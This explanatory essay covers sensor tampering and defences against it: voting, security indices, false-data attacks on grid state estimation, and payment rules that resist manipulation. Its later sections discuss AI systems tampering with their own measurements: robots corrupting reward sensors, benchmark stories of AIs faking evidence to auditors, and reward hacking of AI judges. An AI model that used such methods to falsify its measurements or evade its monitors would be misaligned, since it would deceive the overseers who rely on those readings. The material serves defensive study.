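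Physical tampering tools have reportedly become cheaper too, though AI may not be the cause. In Dealership Guy's *CARFAX warns odometer fraud is rising as used inventory gets more competitive* (2025), a Carfax spokesperson says that odometer rollback tools that once cost thousands of dollars are now cheaper and easier to get. Carfax has a commercial interest in the warning, and the article gives no current price. Pastori and Vergnani had already found such tools for a few hundred euros in 2017, so much of the drop may have come before today's AI models.

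The most plausible effect of AI on sensor tampering is to shorten the time, now years, that tamperers need to work out a new vehicle model. That delay protects the vehicle, and much of the work involves software. If AI cut the delay from three years to three months, the €200 price might not change, but owners could start paying it much sooner. Electricity meters are exposed for longer because utilities expect to keep them for 20 to 30 years, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

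## Redundant sensors and the number that must be corrupted

If corrupting one sensor costs too little, an operator can install several and combine their readings. Industrial plants already do this, mainly to cope with accidental faults. In two-out-of-three voting, three sensors measure the same quantity, such as the pressure in a tank, and the safety system shuts the process down if at least two report a dangerous value. A single faulty sensor therefore can't cause or prevent a shutdown.

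### Voting and overlapping intervals

If *k* of *n* sensors must report danger before a shutdown, a tamperer has to corrupt *k* sensors to cause a false shutdown and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent a necessary one:

| Voting rule | Sensors to corrupt for a false shutdown | Sensors to corrupt to prevent a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| One out of two | 1 | 2 |
| Two out of two | 2 | 1 |
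| Two out of three | 2 | 2 |
| Two out of four | 2 | 3 |

Adding a sensor doesn't always raise the cost of an attack. If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, someone who wants to halt the plant has to corrupt only one and can choose the cheaper.

Voting suits yes-or-no alarms. For readings on a continuous scale, Keith Marzullo developed a method that treats each reading as an interval, such as 19–21°C. The operator assumes that at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty. According to the summary in *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011), the method returns the smallest interval that contains every overlap of *n* − *f* intervals. That interval contains the true value if the assumption is right.

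Suppose the true temperature is 20.5°C, thermometer A reports 19–21°C, B reports 20–22°C, and someone has corrupted C. With *f* = 1, the method finds the temperatures that at least two thermometers allow. If C reports 30–32°C, it overlaps with neither of the others, and the result is 20–21°C. If the tamperer also makes B report 30–32°C, the result is 30–32°C.

Marzullo's method can react sharply to small changes in a reading. If C reports 22–24°C, its interval just touches B's, and the result widens to 20–22°C. If C reports 22.1–24.1°C, the result returns to 20–21°C. When *f* = 1, a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-lowest upper limit. It gives 20–22°C in both cases, so it is more stable, but its result is wider than Marzullo's in the second case.

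One corrupted sensor can still cause a small error. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) assumes that at most *q* of *N* sensors are corrupted, with *q* less than half of *N*. It compares the groups of *N* − *q* sensors and uses the average of a group whose readings agree closely. If each uncorrupted sensor is accurate to within 1 km/h, every reading in a group of only uncorrupted sensors is within 2 km/h of the group's average, so the same is true of the group whose readings agree most closely. That group must include an uncorrupted sensor, so its average is within 3 km/h of the true speed.

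With three sensors, someone who controls one may be able to shift the combined reading by 1.5 km/h, but shifting it by 20 km/h requires controlling two. The cost of corrupting the combined reading therefore jumps once the desired error exceeds what one sensor can produce. A threshold that triggers a payment or a reward should not depend on differences smaller than that limit.

### The security index

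Sensors don't have to measure the same thing to check one another, as long as a known relationship connects their readings. Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, gave a general way to count how many a tamperer must corrupt. They describe a physical system with two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*).

Here *x* lists the physical quantities that describe the system, *y* lists the readings of its *N* sensors, the matrix *A* determines how the quantities change from one step to the next, and the matrix *C* determines what each sensor reads. A history of readings is possible only if it satisfies both equations. The security index, δ, is the smallest number of sensors with at least one nonzero reading in any possible history, excluding the history in which every reading is zero. Because the system is linear, the difference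 between two possible histories is also a possible history, so δ is also the smallest number of sensors whose readings can differ between two distinct possible histories.

This corresponds to the minimum distance of an error-correcting code, the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111, and the minimum distance is 3. Changing one or two bits cannot turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect the error. If only one bit has changed, the receiver can also correct it by taking the majority value.

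Chong and Kuijper prove the same two results for sensors:

- If a tamperer corrupts at least one sensor but fewer than δ, the readings no longer form a possible history, so the operator can detect the tampering.
- If the tamperer corrupts fewer than δ/2 sensors, only one possible history differs from the recorded one in fewer than δ/2 sensors, so the operator can recover the true readings. Two such histories would differ from each other in fewer than δ sensors, which contradicts the definition of δ.

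Three sensors that each measure everything relevant have an index of 3. If two are corrupted, the corruption is detectable because the third sensor's reading differs from theirs, but a two-out-of-three vote would still accept the false value. The cost of getting a false reading accepted is therefore the cost of corrupting two sensors if the system votes and three if it rejects readings that disagree. However, if the system rejects every disagreement, one corrupted sensor is enough to stop it from working.

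In Chong and Kuijper's example, one of two sensors reads the sum of two hidden quantities and the other reads their difference. At each step, the first quantity is multiplied by λ₁ and the second by λ₂. When λ₁ and λ₂ differ, the index is 2, so tampering with one sensor can be detected but not corrected.

For example, let λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, and let the quantities start at 4 and 2. The first sensor reads 6, 5 and 4.5, and the second reads 2, 3 and 3.5. Adding the readings gives 8 each time, and subtracting them gives 4, 2 and 1, so the total stays constant and the difference halves, as the equations require. If someone adds 1 to every reading of the first sensor, the total is still constant, at 9, but the difference becomes 5, 3 and 2, which doesn't halve. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor is responsible, because changing either one could have broken the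 pattern.

If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the index falls to 1, even though the number of sensors stays the same. Both patterns then follow the same rule, so a false history for one sensor can satisfy it without any change to the other.

The theorems assume a linear system with fixed and known equations, no noise and no control inputs. The tamperer may know everything about the system but can change only the sensor readings. In the example, if λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.999, the index is still 2, but the two patterns are so similar that ordinary measurement noise could hide the tampering for a long time.

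*From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) extended the index to systems with unknown disturbances. Sandberg and Teixeira count tampering as undetectable if a natural disturbance could have produced the same readings. Each component *i* that someone could tamper with has its own index, α*ᵢ*. A tamperer who can alter at most *q* components can falsify component *i* persistently and without detection exactly when *q* ≥ α*ᵢ*. The operator can always work out what happened to component *i* exactly when *q* < α*ᵢ*/2.

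Disturbances can make redundancy useless. Sandberg and Teixeira find that when a system has at least as many independent disturbances as measurements, a tamperer can falsify a component without touching any other. Their model is pessimistic because it allows disturbances of any size. An operator who knows that a gust of wind can move a reading by at most 2% can rule out wind as the cause of a larger change.

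### False readings in a power grid

The term "security index" comes from research on power grids. A grid operator estimates the state of the network from more measurements than it needs, and a program flags readings that don't fit the estimate. A measurement's security index is the smallest number of measurements, including that one, that an attacker must change together so that the readings remain consistent with each other.

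*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with five measurements of three unknown quantities. The measurements have security indices of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The fourth has an index of 1 because it is the only one that depends on one of the unknowns, so no other reading can be used to check it. A standard redundancy check flags the fourth measurement but not the first or fifth, either of which a tamperer can falsify without detection by changing two readings.

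Hendrickx and colleagues prove that computing the index is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. It is hard because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. For example, a network with 100 measurements has about 75 million groups of five.

The problem becomes much easier when the operator measures the flow at both ends of every line and the power entering or leaving the grid at every substation. It then reduces to a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the way to divide a network into two parts that gives the lowest total. Each line between the parts adds 2 to the total, for its two flow meters, and each substation at the end of such a line adds 1, for its power meter. Separating a substation that has only one line therefore gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4, and separating one that has lines to two different neighbours gives 4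 + 3 = 7. The index of a line's flow measurement is the lowest total for any cut that separates the line's two ends.

Using this method, an ordinary PC took 0.18 seconds to compute every index in a test network with 118 substations, and 29 seconds in a Polish network with 2,383. When the smaller network had only about half of its measurements, the method took about as long but overestimated some indices. The slower method that Hendrickx and colleagues used as a reference took 118 seconds. An index that is too high makes a measurement look safer than it is, so the faster method could mislead an operator.

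Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested these ideas on control-room software with a simulated grid of 14 substations. About a third of the measurements had an index of 3 or 4, and another third had one between 6 and 10. The rest had an index above 20 or were impossible to falsify undetected. Adding every possible measurement raised the indices, but a tamperer could still falsify the same measurements as before undetected.

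They then falsified the power flow on one line. When they changed only that measurement, the software detected errors above 30 megawatts and discarded the reading. When they changed all seven measurements that had to agree, even an error of 150 megawatts, more than half of the line's nominal flow, set off no bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the software failed to produce an estimate. The false data also raised the number of warnings about possible equipment failures from 2 to 27. An operator might have investigated these warnings, but might also have responded to a problem that didn't exist.

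### When sensors have different costs

The security index counts sensors as if they were all equally hard to corrupt. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review of this research, treat the number of components as a proxy for how likely an attack is: the fewer a tamperer needs, the more likely the attack. To get a cost, an operator has to replace the count with a sum:

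*W* is the lowest total cost of corrupting a group of sensors whose false readings would be accepted together. A group's total cost is the sum of the costs *cᵢ* of corrupting each sensor *i* in it.

The smallest group of sensors that a tamperer must corrupt may not be the cheapest. If a tamperer can succeed by corrupting either two guarded sensors at $5,000 each or three exposed ones at $1,000 each, the index is 2, but corrupting the three exposed sensors costs $3,000 instead of $10,000.

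Defenders can also use the sum to decide where to spend money on protection. Suppose that corrupting the three sensors in a two-out-of-three vote costs $100, $100 and $10,000. Corrupting the vote then costs $200, and making the $10,000 sensor harder to corrupt doesn't change that. Raising the cost of corrupting one of the $100 sensors to $5,000 would raise the total to $5,100.

Hendrickx and colleagues give each line and substation its own cost in their model of the power grid, and the problem still reduces to a minimum cut when suitable measurements are available. The calculation takes no longer than the plain count, so the main obstacle to using it is a lack of realistic costs.

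In *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation*, Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) study a 14-substation test network in which one measurement has an index of 11. They assume that making a measurement unavailable costs half as much as falsifying it, and that the software carries on with the remaining data. The minimum cost then falls from 11 to 6, because the attacker has to falsify only one measurement and can make the other ten unavailable (1 + 10 × 0.5). An operator who treats missing readings as harmless could therefore overestimate the cost by more than 80%.

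The ratio of one half is an assumption, and the units are not money. Pan and colleagues also describe the lack of realistic data on the likelihood of such an attack as an unsolved issue. Recorded prices of tampered meters and odometers could supply a few of the missing costs, but each customer wanted only one false instrument.

### When one action reaches several sensors

Adding up the costs of corrupting each sensor can overstate the total if one action can corrupt several of them. Suppose that corrupting each of three pressure sensors costs $5,000, so that corrupting a two-out-of-three vote appears to cost $10,000. If one maintenance password lets someone recalibrate all three, and an employee would sell it for $800, corrupting the vote costs at most $800. Adding more sensors with the same password wouldn't raise that limit.

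A shared supplier creates the same problem, since a corrupt employee at the manufacturer could alter the software of every sensor it sells. A shared cable or signing key can also create it, as can a shared site where one key opens the cabinet holding all the instruments. Someone who changes the thing being measured may not need to touch any of the sensors.

The test by Teixeira and colleagues includes a mild case of this. The seven measurements that had to change came from five substations, and each substation usually sends its data through a single unit, so a tamperer would need to break into only five units. They note that the index can account for this by not counting additional measurements once the tamperer has access to them.

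A more general remedy is to assign costs to actions instead of sensors. The operator lists each action a tamperer could take, its cost, and the sensors it would corrupt, then looks for the lowest-cost set of actions that corrupts enough sensors. If one action would corrupt all of them, its cost is an upper limit on the cost of tampering, however many sensors there are.

Even if each sensor must be corrupted separately, corrupting several identical sensors may cost less than the sum of their individual costs, because the tamperer pays to develop a method only once. If developing the method costs $10,000 and applying it costs $500 per sensor, corrupting one sensor costs $10,500 and corrupting three costs $11,500, which is less than 10% more. Under WELMEC's scoring rules for measuring instruments, the extra sensors might not raise the score at all, because repeating the same step doesn't change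 the highest score for any factor.

Buying sensors from different manufacturers forces the tamperer to spend more on developing attacks. This helps only if the part of the system under attack also differs between sensors, since three brands of thermometer may still send their readings through the same computer.

### Estimating common-cause failure

Safety engineers have a similar problem with accidents. A common-cause failure is one event that makes several sensors wrong together, such as a flood, a power surge or a technician who makes the same calibration mistake on each. The usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each sensor's failures affects all the sensors and the rest are independent. If each of three sensors has a chance *u* of being in a failed state, the chance that at least two have failed is roughly

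3((1 − β)*u*)² + β*u*.

Suppose each sensor fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would fail on about one day in 330,000. If 5% of the failures were shared, the vote would fail on about one day in 19,000, and shared failures would account for about 95% of the vote's failures. Adding more sensors of the same kind would do little to make the system safer.

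Engineers estimate β from maintenance records when they have enough. Otherwise they can use a checklist such as the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The checklist gives points for measures like separating the sensors physically, using different technologies and having different people maintain them. The total determines β, which is typically between 1% and 10% for sensors.

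A value of β estimated from accidents doesn't apply to tampering. It measures how often shared failures happen by chance, whereas a tamperer can choose a shared weakness every time. If a stolen password can corrupt all three sensors and is the cheapest method, a rational tamperer will use it in every attempt, even if it has never caused an accident. The accident records wouldn't show this weakness, so the estimate of β would be low.

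The estimate can also be too pessimistic. A lightning strike that destroys all three sensors counts towards β, but it does little to help someone who needs them to agree on a particular false temperature. Accidental failures often produce readings that disagree or are obviously wrong, and a tamperer can avoid both.

*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022), which develops methods related to Marzullo's, counts both malfunctions and adversarial interference as faults. This is reasonable for the guarantee, which depends only on how many readings are false. But the operator also has to decide how many false readings to allow for, and accident statistics are a poor basis for that decision. The checklist is still useful for identifying shared locations, technologies and maintenance teams that a tamperer might exploit.

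### Recent work on secure state estimation

Secure state estimation means working out a system's true state when some of its sensors are corrupted. A central result is that an operator can do this with *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the readings would still determine the state after any 2*q* sensors were removed. For sensor attacks in the linear model, this condition is equivalent to *q* being less than half the security index. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the central result to a controller based on machine learning.

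The controller in that paper helps run a mobile phone network, and a separate monitor is supposed to keep it within safe limits. As more of the monitor's sensors are corrupted, its guarantee fails abruptly rather than weakening gradually. With an index of 5, for example, the operator can recover the true state when two sensors are corrupted but has no such guarantee when three are. The most important cost to know is therefore that of corrupting the third sensor.

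Anand and colleagues warn that the index may also change drastically with the system's parameters, so a power grid that is secure in one configuration may not be secure after a small local grid disconnects from it. They list as open problems the lack of measures for nonlinear systems facing undetected attacks and methods that are too slow for networks the size of the Swedish grid, which has about 3,100 state variables. The first problem also applies to robots that walk or handle objects, because they are usually nonlinear.

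Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, prove that an operator can compute the index without an accurate model of the system, using recorded inputs and readings, if the records are long and varied enough. Their version also covers tampering with actuators, the devices that carry out a controller's commands. The proof assumes records without noise and treats some sensors as protected and so impossible to corrupt. In a cost estimate, a lock or an authentication system would only raise the price of corrupting a sensor.

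These checks can still work when the sensor data are encrypted. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) modifies the encryption so that a warning signal can be read without the secret key while the sensor data stay encrypted. To rule out undetectable attacks, it assumes that at most *k* sensors are corrupt and that the system's state could still be determined after removing any *k* sensors.

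Most of these guarantees assume a limit on the number of corrupted sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) allows the attacker to know the whole system and its defences, but assumes that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of sensors and never switches to others. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) likewise reviews ways to estimate attacks that affect only a few sensors, and focuses on false signals that stay constant.

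The theorems include no reason for a tamperer to stop at the limit, but an estimate of the cost could provide one. If each sensor costs $5,000 to corrupt separately and the tamperer stands to gain $12,000, corrupting three would lose money, so it may be reasonable to plan for two. But if a single $800 action would corrupt every sensor, no limit below the total number of sensors is justified.

When a robot learns from redundant sensors, how the readings are combined may matter as much as how many there are. If the reward uses the average of three readings, corrupting one sensor raises the reward a little, and training can reinforce that behaviour before the robot discovers how to corrupt another. If the reward uses the middle reading, corrupting one sensor gains the robot little or nothing, so it has to corrupt two in the same attempt before training has much to reinforce.

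Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt of accidentally corrupting each of the three sensors, independently of the others. In 5,040 attempts, the length of a training run in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, it would corrupt at least one sensor about 15 times, but the chance that it would ever corrupt two in the same attempt is about 1.5%. This protection disappears if the sensors are close enough together for one movement of the robot's arm to affect two of them.

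## Cross-checking different kinds of sensors

One movement of a robot arm may affect two sensors, but changing the thing they measure can affect all of them. This is called source manipulation, and it produces misleading readings even though every sensor works correctly. The security index does not cover it, because the index counts the sensors a tamperer must corrupt and source manipulation requires corrupting none.

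*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a landowner who sells carbon credits. A buyer pays for carbon stored in the soil, and a computer model estimates the amount from the light the soil reflects. Moisture changes that light, and most of the models tested in the paper give higher estimates for drier soil. A landowner who dries the site before the measurement can therefore earn money for carbon that isn't there. More instruments of the same type wouldn't help, because they would all give the same inflated estimate.

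A different kind of sensor may expose the manipulation. In the 2017 simulation of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, a touch sensor on the fingers would have registered no contact. A sensor of the same kind in another place may also expose it. Heating the air around the Paris thermometer would not have warmed the nearby stations, which recorded no spike.

### Which false claims the readings can rule out

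Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, asked when a payment system can get the truth from someone who controls what the sensors detect. They call this person the source, and the people or devices that report readings the observers. Let *L*(*x*) be the set of all patterns of readings (strictly, probability distributions) that the source can produce when the truth is *x*. The source is identifiable if

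*L*(*x*₁) ∩ *L*(*x*₂) = ∅ whenever *x*₁ ≠ *x*₂,

which means that the source can never produce the same pattern under two different truths.

If this condition fails, no payment rule can make honesty strictly the best choice. Suppose the source can produce the same pattern whether the truth is *x*₁ or *x*₂. The rule would have to pay more for claiming *x*₁ when *x*₁ is true and more for claiming *x*₂ when *x*₂ is true, but the readings are the same in both cases. If the condition holds, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule under which nobody gains by being the only one to lie.

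One application is checking a device's claim about where it is. Observers estimate the device's distance from how long it takes to reply. The device can delay its replies to appear farther away, but it can't appear closer. Suppose two observers stand at the 0 km and 10 km marks of a road, and the device is at 4 km. Its distances from them are 4 km and 6 km. To pass as being at 7 km, it would need distances of 7 km and 3 km, and it can't shorten the second. If the observers stand at 0 km and 2 km instead, the true distances are 4 km and 2 km, and the false claim requires 7 km and 5 km. The device can produce both by delaying its replies. In general, the observers have to surround every place where the device could be, so adding a third observer at 1 km wouldn't help.

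The observers must also be independent of the source. If the device's owner runs the observer at 10 km, only the one at 0 km can contradict the device's report, and the device can again report being farther away. Milionis and colleagues prove that the condition has to hold for the observers outside any coalition with the source. In a network that anyone can join, a source can sign up as its own observer, and no payment rule of this kind can prevent it, so the network needs some other control over who takes part.

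Identifiability rules out identical patterns but still allows patterns so similar that an operator would need an enormous number of measurements to tell them apart.

### Why the sensors must respond by different amounts

Milionis and colleagues worked with readings that take separate values, such as "yes" and "no". Song and colleagues extended the idea to continuous readings, with the model

*Yᵢ* = *θ* + *αᵢs* + *εᵢ*.

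Here *Yᵢ* is the reading of sensor *i*, *θ* is the true value, *s* is the strength of the manipulation (0 under honest behavior), *αᵢ* is the sensor's sensitivity to it, and *εᵢ* is random noise.

Suppose the soil contains 20 grams of carbon per kilogram and the landowner dries it until *s* = 4. Ignoring noise, a sensor with a sensitivity of 1 reads 24 and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 reads 22. The difference of 2 is half of *s*, so the buyer can work out that *s* is 4 and the true value is 20. If both sensors had a sensitivity of 1, both would read 24, as they would for untreated soil with 24 grams of carbon per kilogram.

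Song and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the landowner's best choice if and only if the sensors' sensitivities are not all equal. The theorem covers rules that depend only on the reported readings and never pay an honest landowner less for having more carbon. It also assumes that the people who report the readings don't collude.

Every such rule fails if all the sensors have the same sensitivity *α*. Drying soil with a true value of *θ* then produces the same readings, noise included, as leaving alone soil with a true value of *θ* + *αs*, so the rule has to pay the same in both cases. Since the rule pays an honest landowner at least as much for more carbon, the manipulator earns at least as much as an honest landowner with the same soil. A rule that penalized high readings could avoid this problem, but it would no longer pay for carbon. Taking the median or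 discarding outliers doesn't help, because drying shifts every reading by the same amount.

When the sensitivities differ, the buyer can estimate *θ* and *s* jointly by weighted least squares, a standard method that finds the pair of values that best fits the readings, with more weight on the more accurate sensors. On average, the estimate of *θ* doesn't rise with *s*, so drying the soil earns nothing. Adding a penalty that grows with the estimate of *s* makes drying the soil a loss.

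The theorem assumes that manipulation is free, which is the worst case for the buyer. *C* is then zero in the inequality *G* < *C* + *qL*, so all the deterrence has to come from the payment rule. Identical sensors can still be safe if changing the thing they measure costs more than it earns. Drying a large field may cost that much, but warming the air around a thermometer probably doesn't.

### The soil-carbon test

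Song and colleagues tested the method on 37,280 samples of European mineral soil with known carbon content. They trained eight machine learning models to estimate carbon from the reflected light, and treated each model as a sensor. They measured the sensitivities by altering the recorded light as moisture would. With the largest sensitivity set to 1, the others ranged from 0.004 to 0.716.

They then put these sensitivities and the models' typical errors into the equation and simulated manipulation of increasing strength. At full strength, *s* equals the true carbon content, so the most sensitive model's reading doubles on average. The results for some of the methods were:

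| Method of combining the readings | Average error, no manipulation | Average error, full manipulation | Bias, full manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by accuracy | 24% | 61% | +57% |
| Simple average | 25% | 58% | +53% |
| Median | 28% | 61% | +55% |
| Joint estimate of carbon and manipulation | 57% | 57% | −1.3% |

The joint estimate nearly eliminates the bias, but it more than doubles the error for an honest landowner. Inferring the manipulation from differences between noisy readings adds noise to the carbon estimate. Even under full manipulation, its average error on a single site is only slightly lower than that of the other methods. The benefit appears over many sites, because random errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, an average error of 57% per site shrinks to roughly 6% over 100 sites, while a bias of 57% stays the same.

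For the same reason, a joint estimate probably suits a robot's reward better than a safety alarm, which has to be right each time. Training averages over many noisy rewards, but it would reinforce whatever behaviour a biased reward favours.

In a second test, Song and colleagues ran the trained models on altered recordings from 7,456 samples instead of using the equation. Simulated wetting moved the ordinary averages and the median from about 14% too high to between 47% and 55% too low. The joint estimate stayed between 17% and 26% too high. It removed most of the effect of moisture but did not correct the models' own errors. On unaltered samples, it was slightly more biased than the simpler methods.

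### The stake needed to deter a landowner

A buyer who doesn't want to accept the 57% error can pay according to the accuracy-weighted average and require a stake, which the landowner forfeits if the estimated manipulation exceeds a threshold. Let *P* be the chance that the test detects a manipulator and *a* the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest landowner. With a stake of *M*, the manipulator expects to lose *PM* and the honest landowner *aM*. Only the difference discourages manipulation, so the smallest sufficient stake is

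*M* = *G*/(*P* − *a*).

Song and colleagues work this out for one hectare at a price of $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. An honest landowner earns $4,269 per round of measurement, and a manipulation equal to 20% of the true value adds $483. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags this manipulation only 7.7% of the time. Manipulating therefore raises the landowner's chance of being flagged by just 2.7 percentage points, so the stake has to be $17,785, almost 37 times the gain, to offset it.

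Detection is weak because the estimate of *s* has a standard deviation of 18.1 grams per kilogram, almost as large as the median soil sample's carbon content of 19.9 grams per kilogram. Going from three sensors to twenty raises the chance of catching a 50% manipulation only from 10% to 17%. Shared errors help more, because the test compares the sensors' readings with one another and an error common to all of them cancels out. When the correlation between errors rises from 0 to 0.9, the chance of catching the same manipulation with the eight models rises from 14% to 47%.

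The stake is expensive for honest landowners. A 5% chance of losing $17,785 to a false alarm is an expected loss of about $890 per round, which is more than a fifth of their income from the credits and nearly twice what the manipulator would have gained. The buyer could pay every landowner a fixed sum to cover the average loss without weakening the deterrent, but some honest landowners would still lose the whole stake. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the expected loss to about $640, but the formula then requires a stake of around $64,000.

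A stake set for a 20% manipulation is slightly too low for smaller ones. The formula gives a stake of about $19,500 for a 10% manipulation, and the figure approaches $21,300 as the manipulation shrinks towards zero. A 100% manipulation requires about $9,900, because the chance of detection grows faster than the gain. The best strategy for a landowner who wants to cheat is therefore to cheat by a small amount each time.

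The voting system that Liu and colleagues proposed for prediction markets needs far smaller stakes relative to the gain, but it assumes perfect enforcement (*P* = 1 and *a* = 0). That is much harder to achieve with physical readings.

### Manipulation that the sensors cannot distinguish

The theorem covers one known kind of manipulation. If the landowner can choose among *k* kinds, telling them apart requires at least *k* + 1 sensors, and each kind must leave its own pattern in the readings. A manipulation that moves every reading by the same amount leaves no such pattern.

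Comparing the models probably wouldn't catch a landowner who handed over soil from a richer field. All eight models would correctly report more carbon, and their readings would look like those of an honest landowner with better soil. Song and colleagues note that their rule doesn't establish that a sample came from the right piece of land. The models also interpret the same recorded light, so they provide a check on moisture but not on the recording itself. An operator can test sensor diversity only against manipulations that somebody has thought of, which is also why estimates of the cost to corrupt a sensor are too high.

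Song and colleagues simulated the moisture from the known effects of water on reflected light, because no open dataset contains measurements of the same soils wet and dry. Sensitivities measured in real fields may differ from the simulated ones, and may change with the season or soil type.

All eight reporters can also collude to produce a uniform shift by adding the same amount to their readings. The payment then rises, and the test doesn't detect the change. If only some of them did this, their reports would disagree with the rest, and they would lose part of their own payment, which depends on how well each report predicts the others.

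A corrupt minority is easier to handle, as *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated with 12 small robots. The robots used cheap cameras and had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable. Each robot put down a deposit with its report, and the group reached a decision only once more than two-thirds of the available deposits backed a claim. With a higher threshold, a third of the robots could have blocked every decision by staying silent, while a lower one would have let fewer than a third force a false result.

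In 200 trials with real robots, up to four robots attacked together. Some reported the wrong landmarks as valuable, some refused to vote, and some blocked the other robots' view and switched on blue lights. The swarm rejected every false claim the attackers started. But repainting a landmark would presumably have misled all 12 robots, since they were the same model with the same kind of camera.

### Tampering that makes every measurement agree

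An AI system may tamper with its measurements well enough that they all agree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, released by Redwood Research in 2023, provides four datasets for testing whether a detector can distinguish real success from tampering that makes every measurement indicate success.

The simplest dataset consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the shine, hardness and written description of the vault's contents. In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and the protector's code fakes the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is still there. Another dataset contains stories by GPT-4 in which an AI system must reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. Some of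 the AI systems plan to fake the evidence.

Redwood trained language models to predict the measurements, then searched the models' internal calculations for signs of tampering. The detectors could learn from a set of trusted cases, in which the measurements were always right. The other cases included measurements but no labels showing whether they were right. One technique trained a detector to separate the trusted cases from those in which the measurements disagreed, in the hope that it would also flag tampering that had falsified every measurement.

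Four techniques did better than simple baselines on the vault programs. The technique based on disagreement did best on the stories but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on a dataset about edited texts, though a detector trained on the true answers did much better. No technique beat the baselines on the last dataset, where the task was to judge whether code worked correctly. All the examples were fixed in advance, so even the better results may not hold against an AI system that learns to avoid the detector.

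The disagreement technique depends on failed tampering attempts leaving evidence. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their recordings contradict each other, which usually doesn't happen when the system simply fails at a task. Redwood suspects the technique did worse on the last two datasets partly because they contain no such evidence.

Cross-checking could be an advantage when a robot practises in view of its sensors. A robot that rarely corrupts a sensor by accident will usually corrupt only one at a time, and each attempt could produce a reading that disagrees with the others and warns the operator. An outsider, however, can practise out of the operator's sight.

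### Adding and predicting sensors

The benchmark drew on earlier research into how people could find out what an AI system knows but doesn't report. Researchers had debated in online forums whether extra sensors could solve this problem. One proposal was to install sensors without telling the system. Critics replied that a capable system might notice them or guess their positions from what it knew about the operator. A defender suggested training the system only on data from before the installation and leaving out information about the operator's habits. This approach seems more promising for a system that has finished training than for a robot that moves around the room and keeps learning.

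Another proposal was to train a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then ask it what an imaginary camera or microphone would have recorded. Because the model would be trained only on real sensors, its answers about imaginary ones might be meaningless. Also, if the AI system would have tampered with the imaginary camera had it existed, the correct prediction is a false picture. One suggested remedy was to damage a sensor on purpose, replace it with an identical new one and join the two recordings, so that the model learns to predict what an undamaged sensor would show. A sceptic answered that the model might instead learn to imitate whatever process had produced the training data.

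Researchers also considered inspecting the scene afterwards, for example with a newly built X-ray machine. But if the AI system designs the inspection, the tampering could happen through the inspection itself. The critics described possible failures and did not argue that they were likely.

One participant asked whether operators could keep adding sensors until fooling all of them was no easier than doing the task honestly. Adding sensors works if each new one makes tampering harder, but not if the same manipulation fools the new sensor too. The theorem by Song and colleagues shows that, in a simple case, a new sensor helps only if the resulting set contains sensors with different sensitivities.

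Later work has tested detectors against false readings that agree with one another. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) compares readings from pedestrian sensors with a physically constrained simulation. This method detected simple attacks, such as replaying old data, earlier than a strong rival method in 71% of cases, though usually only by hours. When the false readings were consistent across the corrupted sensors, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse. All the methods were slow to catch a false trend that grew over thirty days, because the error in any one hour was smaller than the normal variation. A patient tamperer may therefore face a low risk of detection even from a good cross-check.

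### Whether AI monitors are independent checks

An operator with only one camera could have several AI models examine its images. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the less each additional model adds as a check.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit that resembles the one for sensors with equal sensitivities. They treat each AI judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as those for a better answer without that shared error. Detecting the shared error therefore requires evidence beyond the scores, such as a problem with a known solution, however many judges there are.

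Partly shared errors also reduce the value of a panel. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

*J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and prompts. They were worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three.

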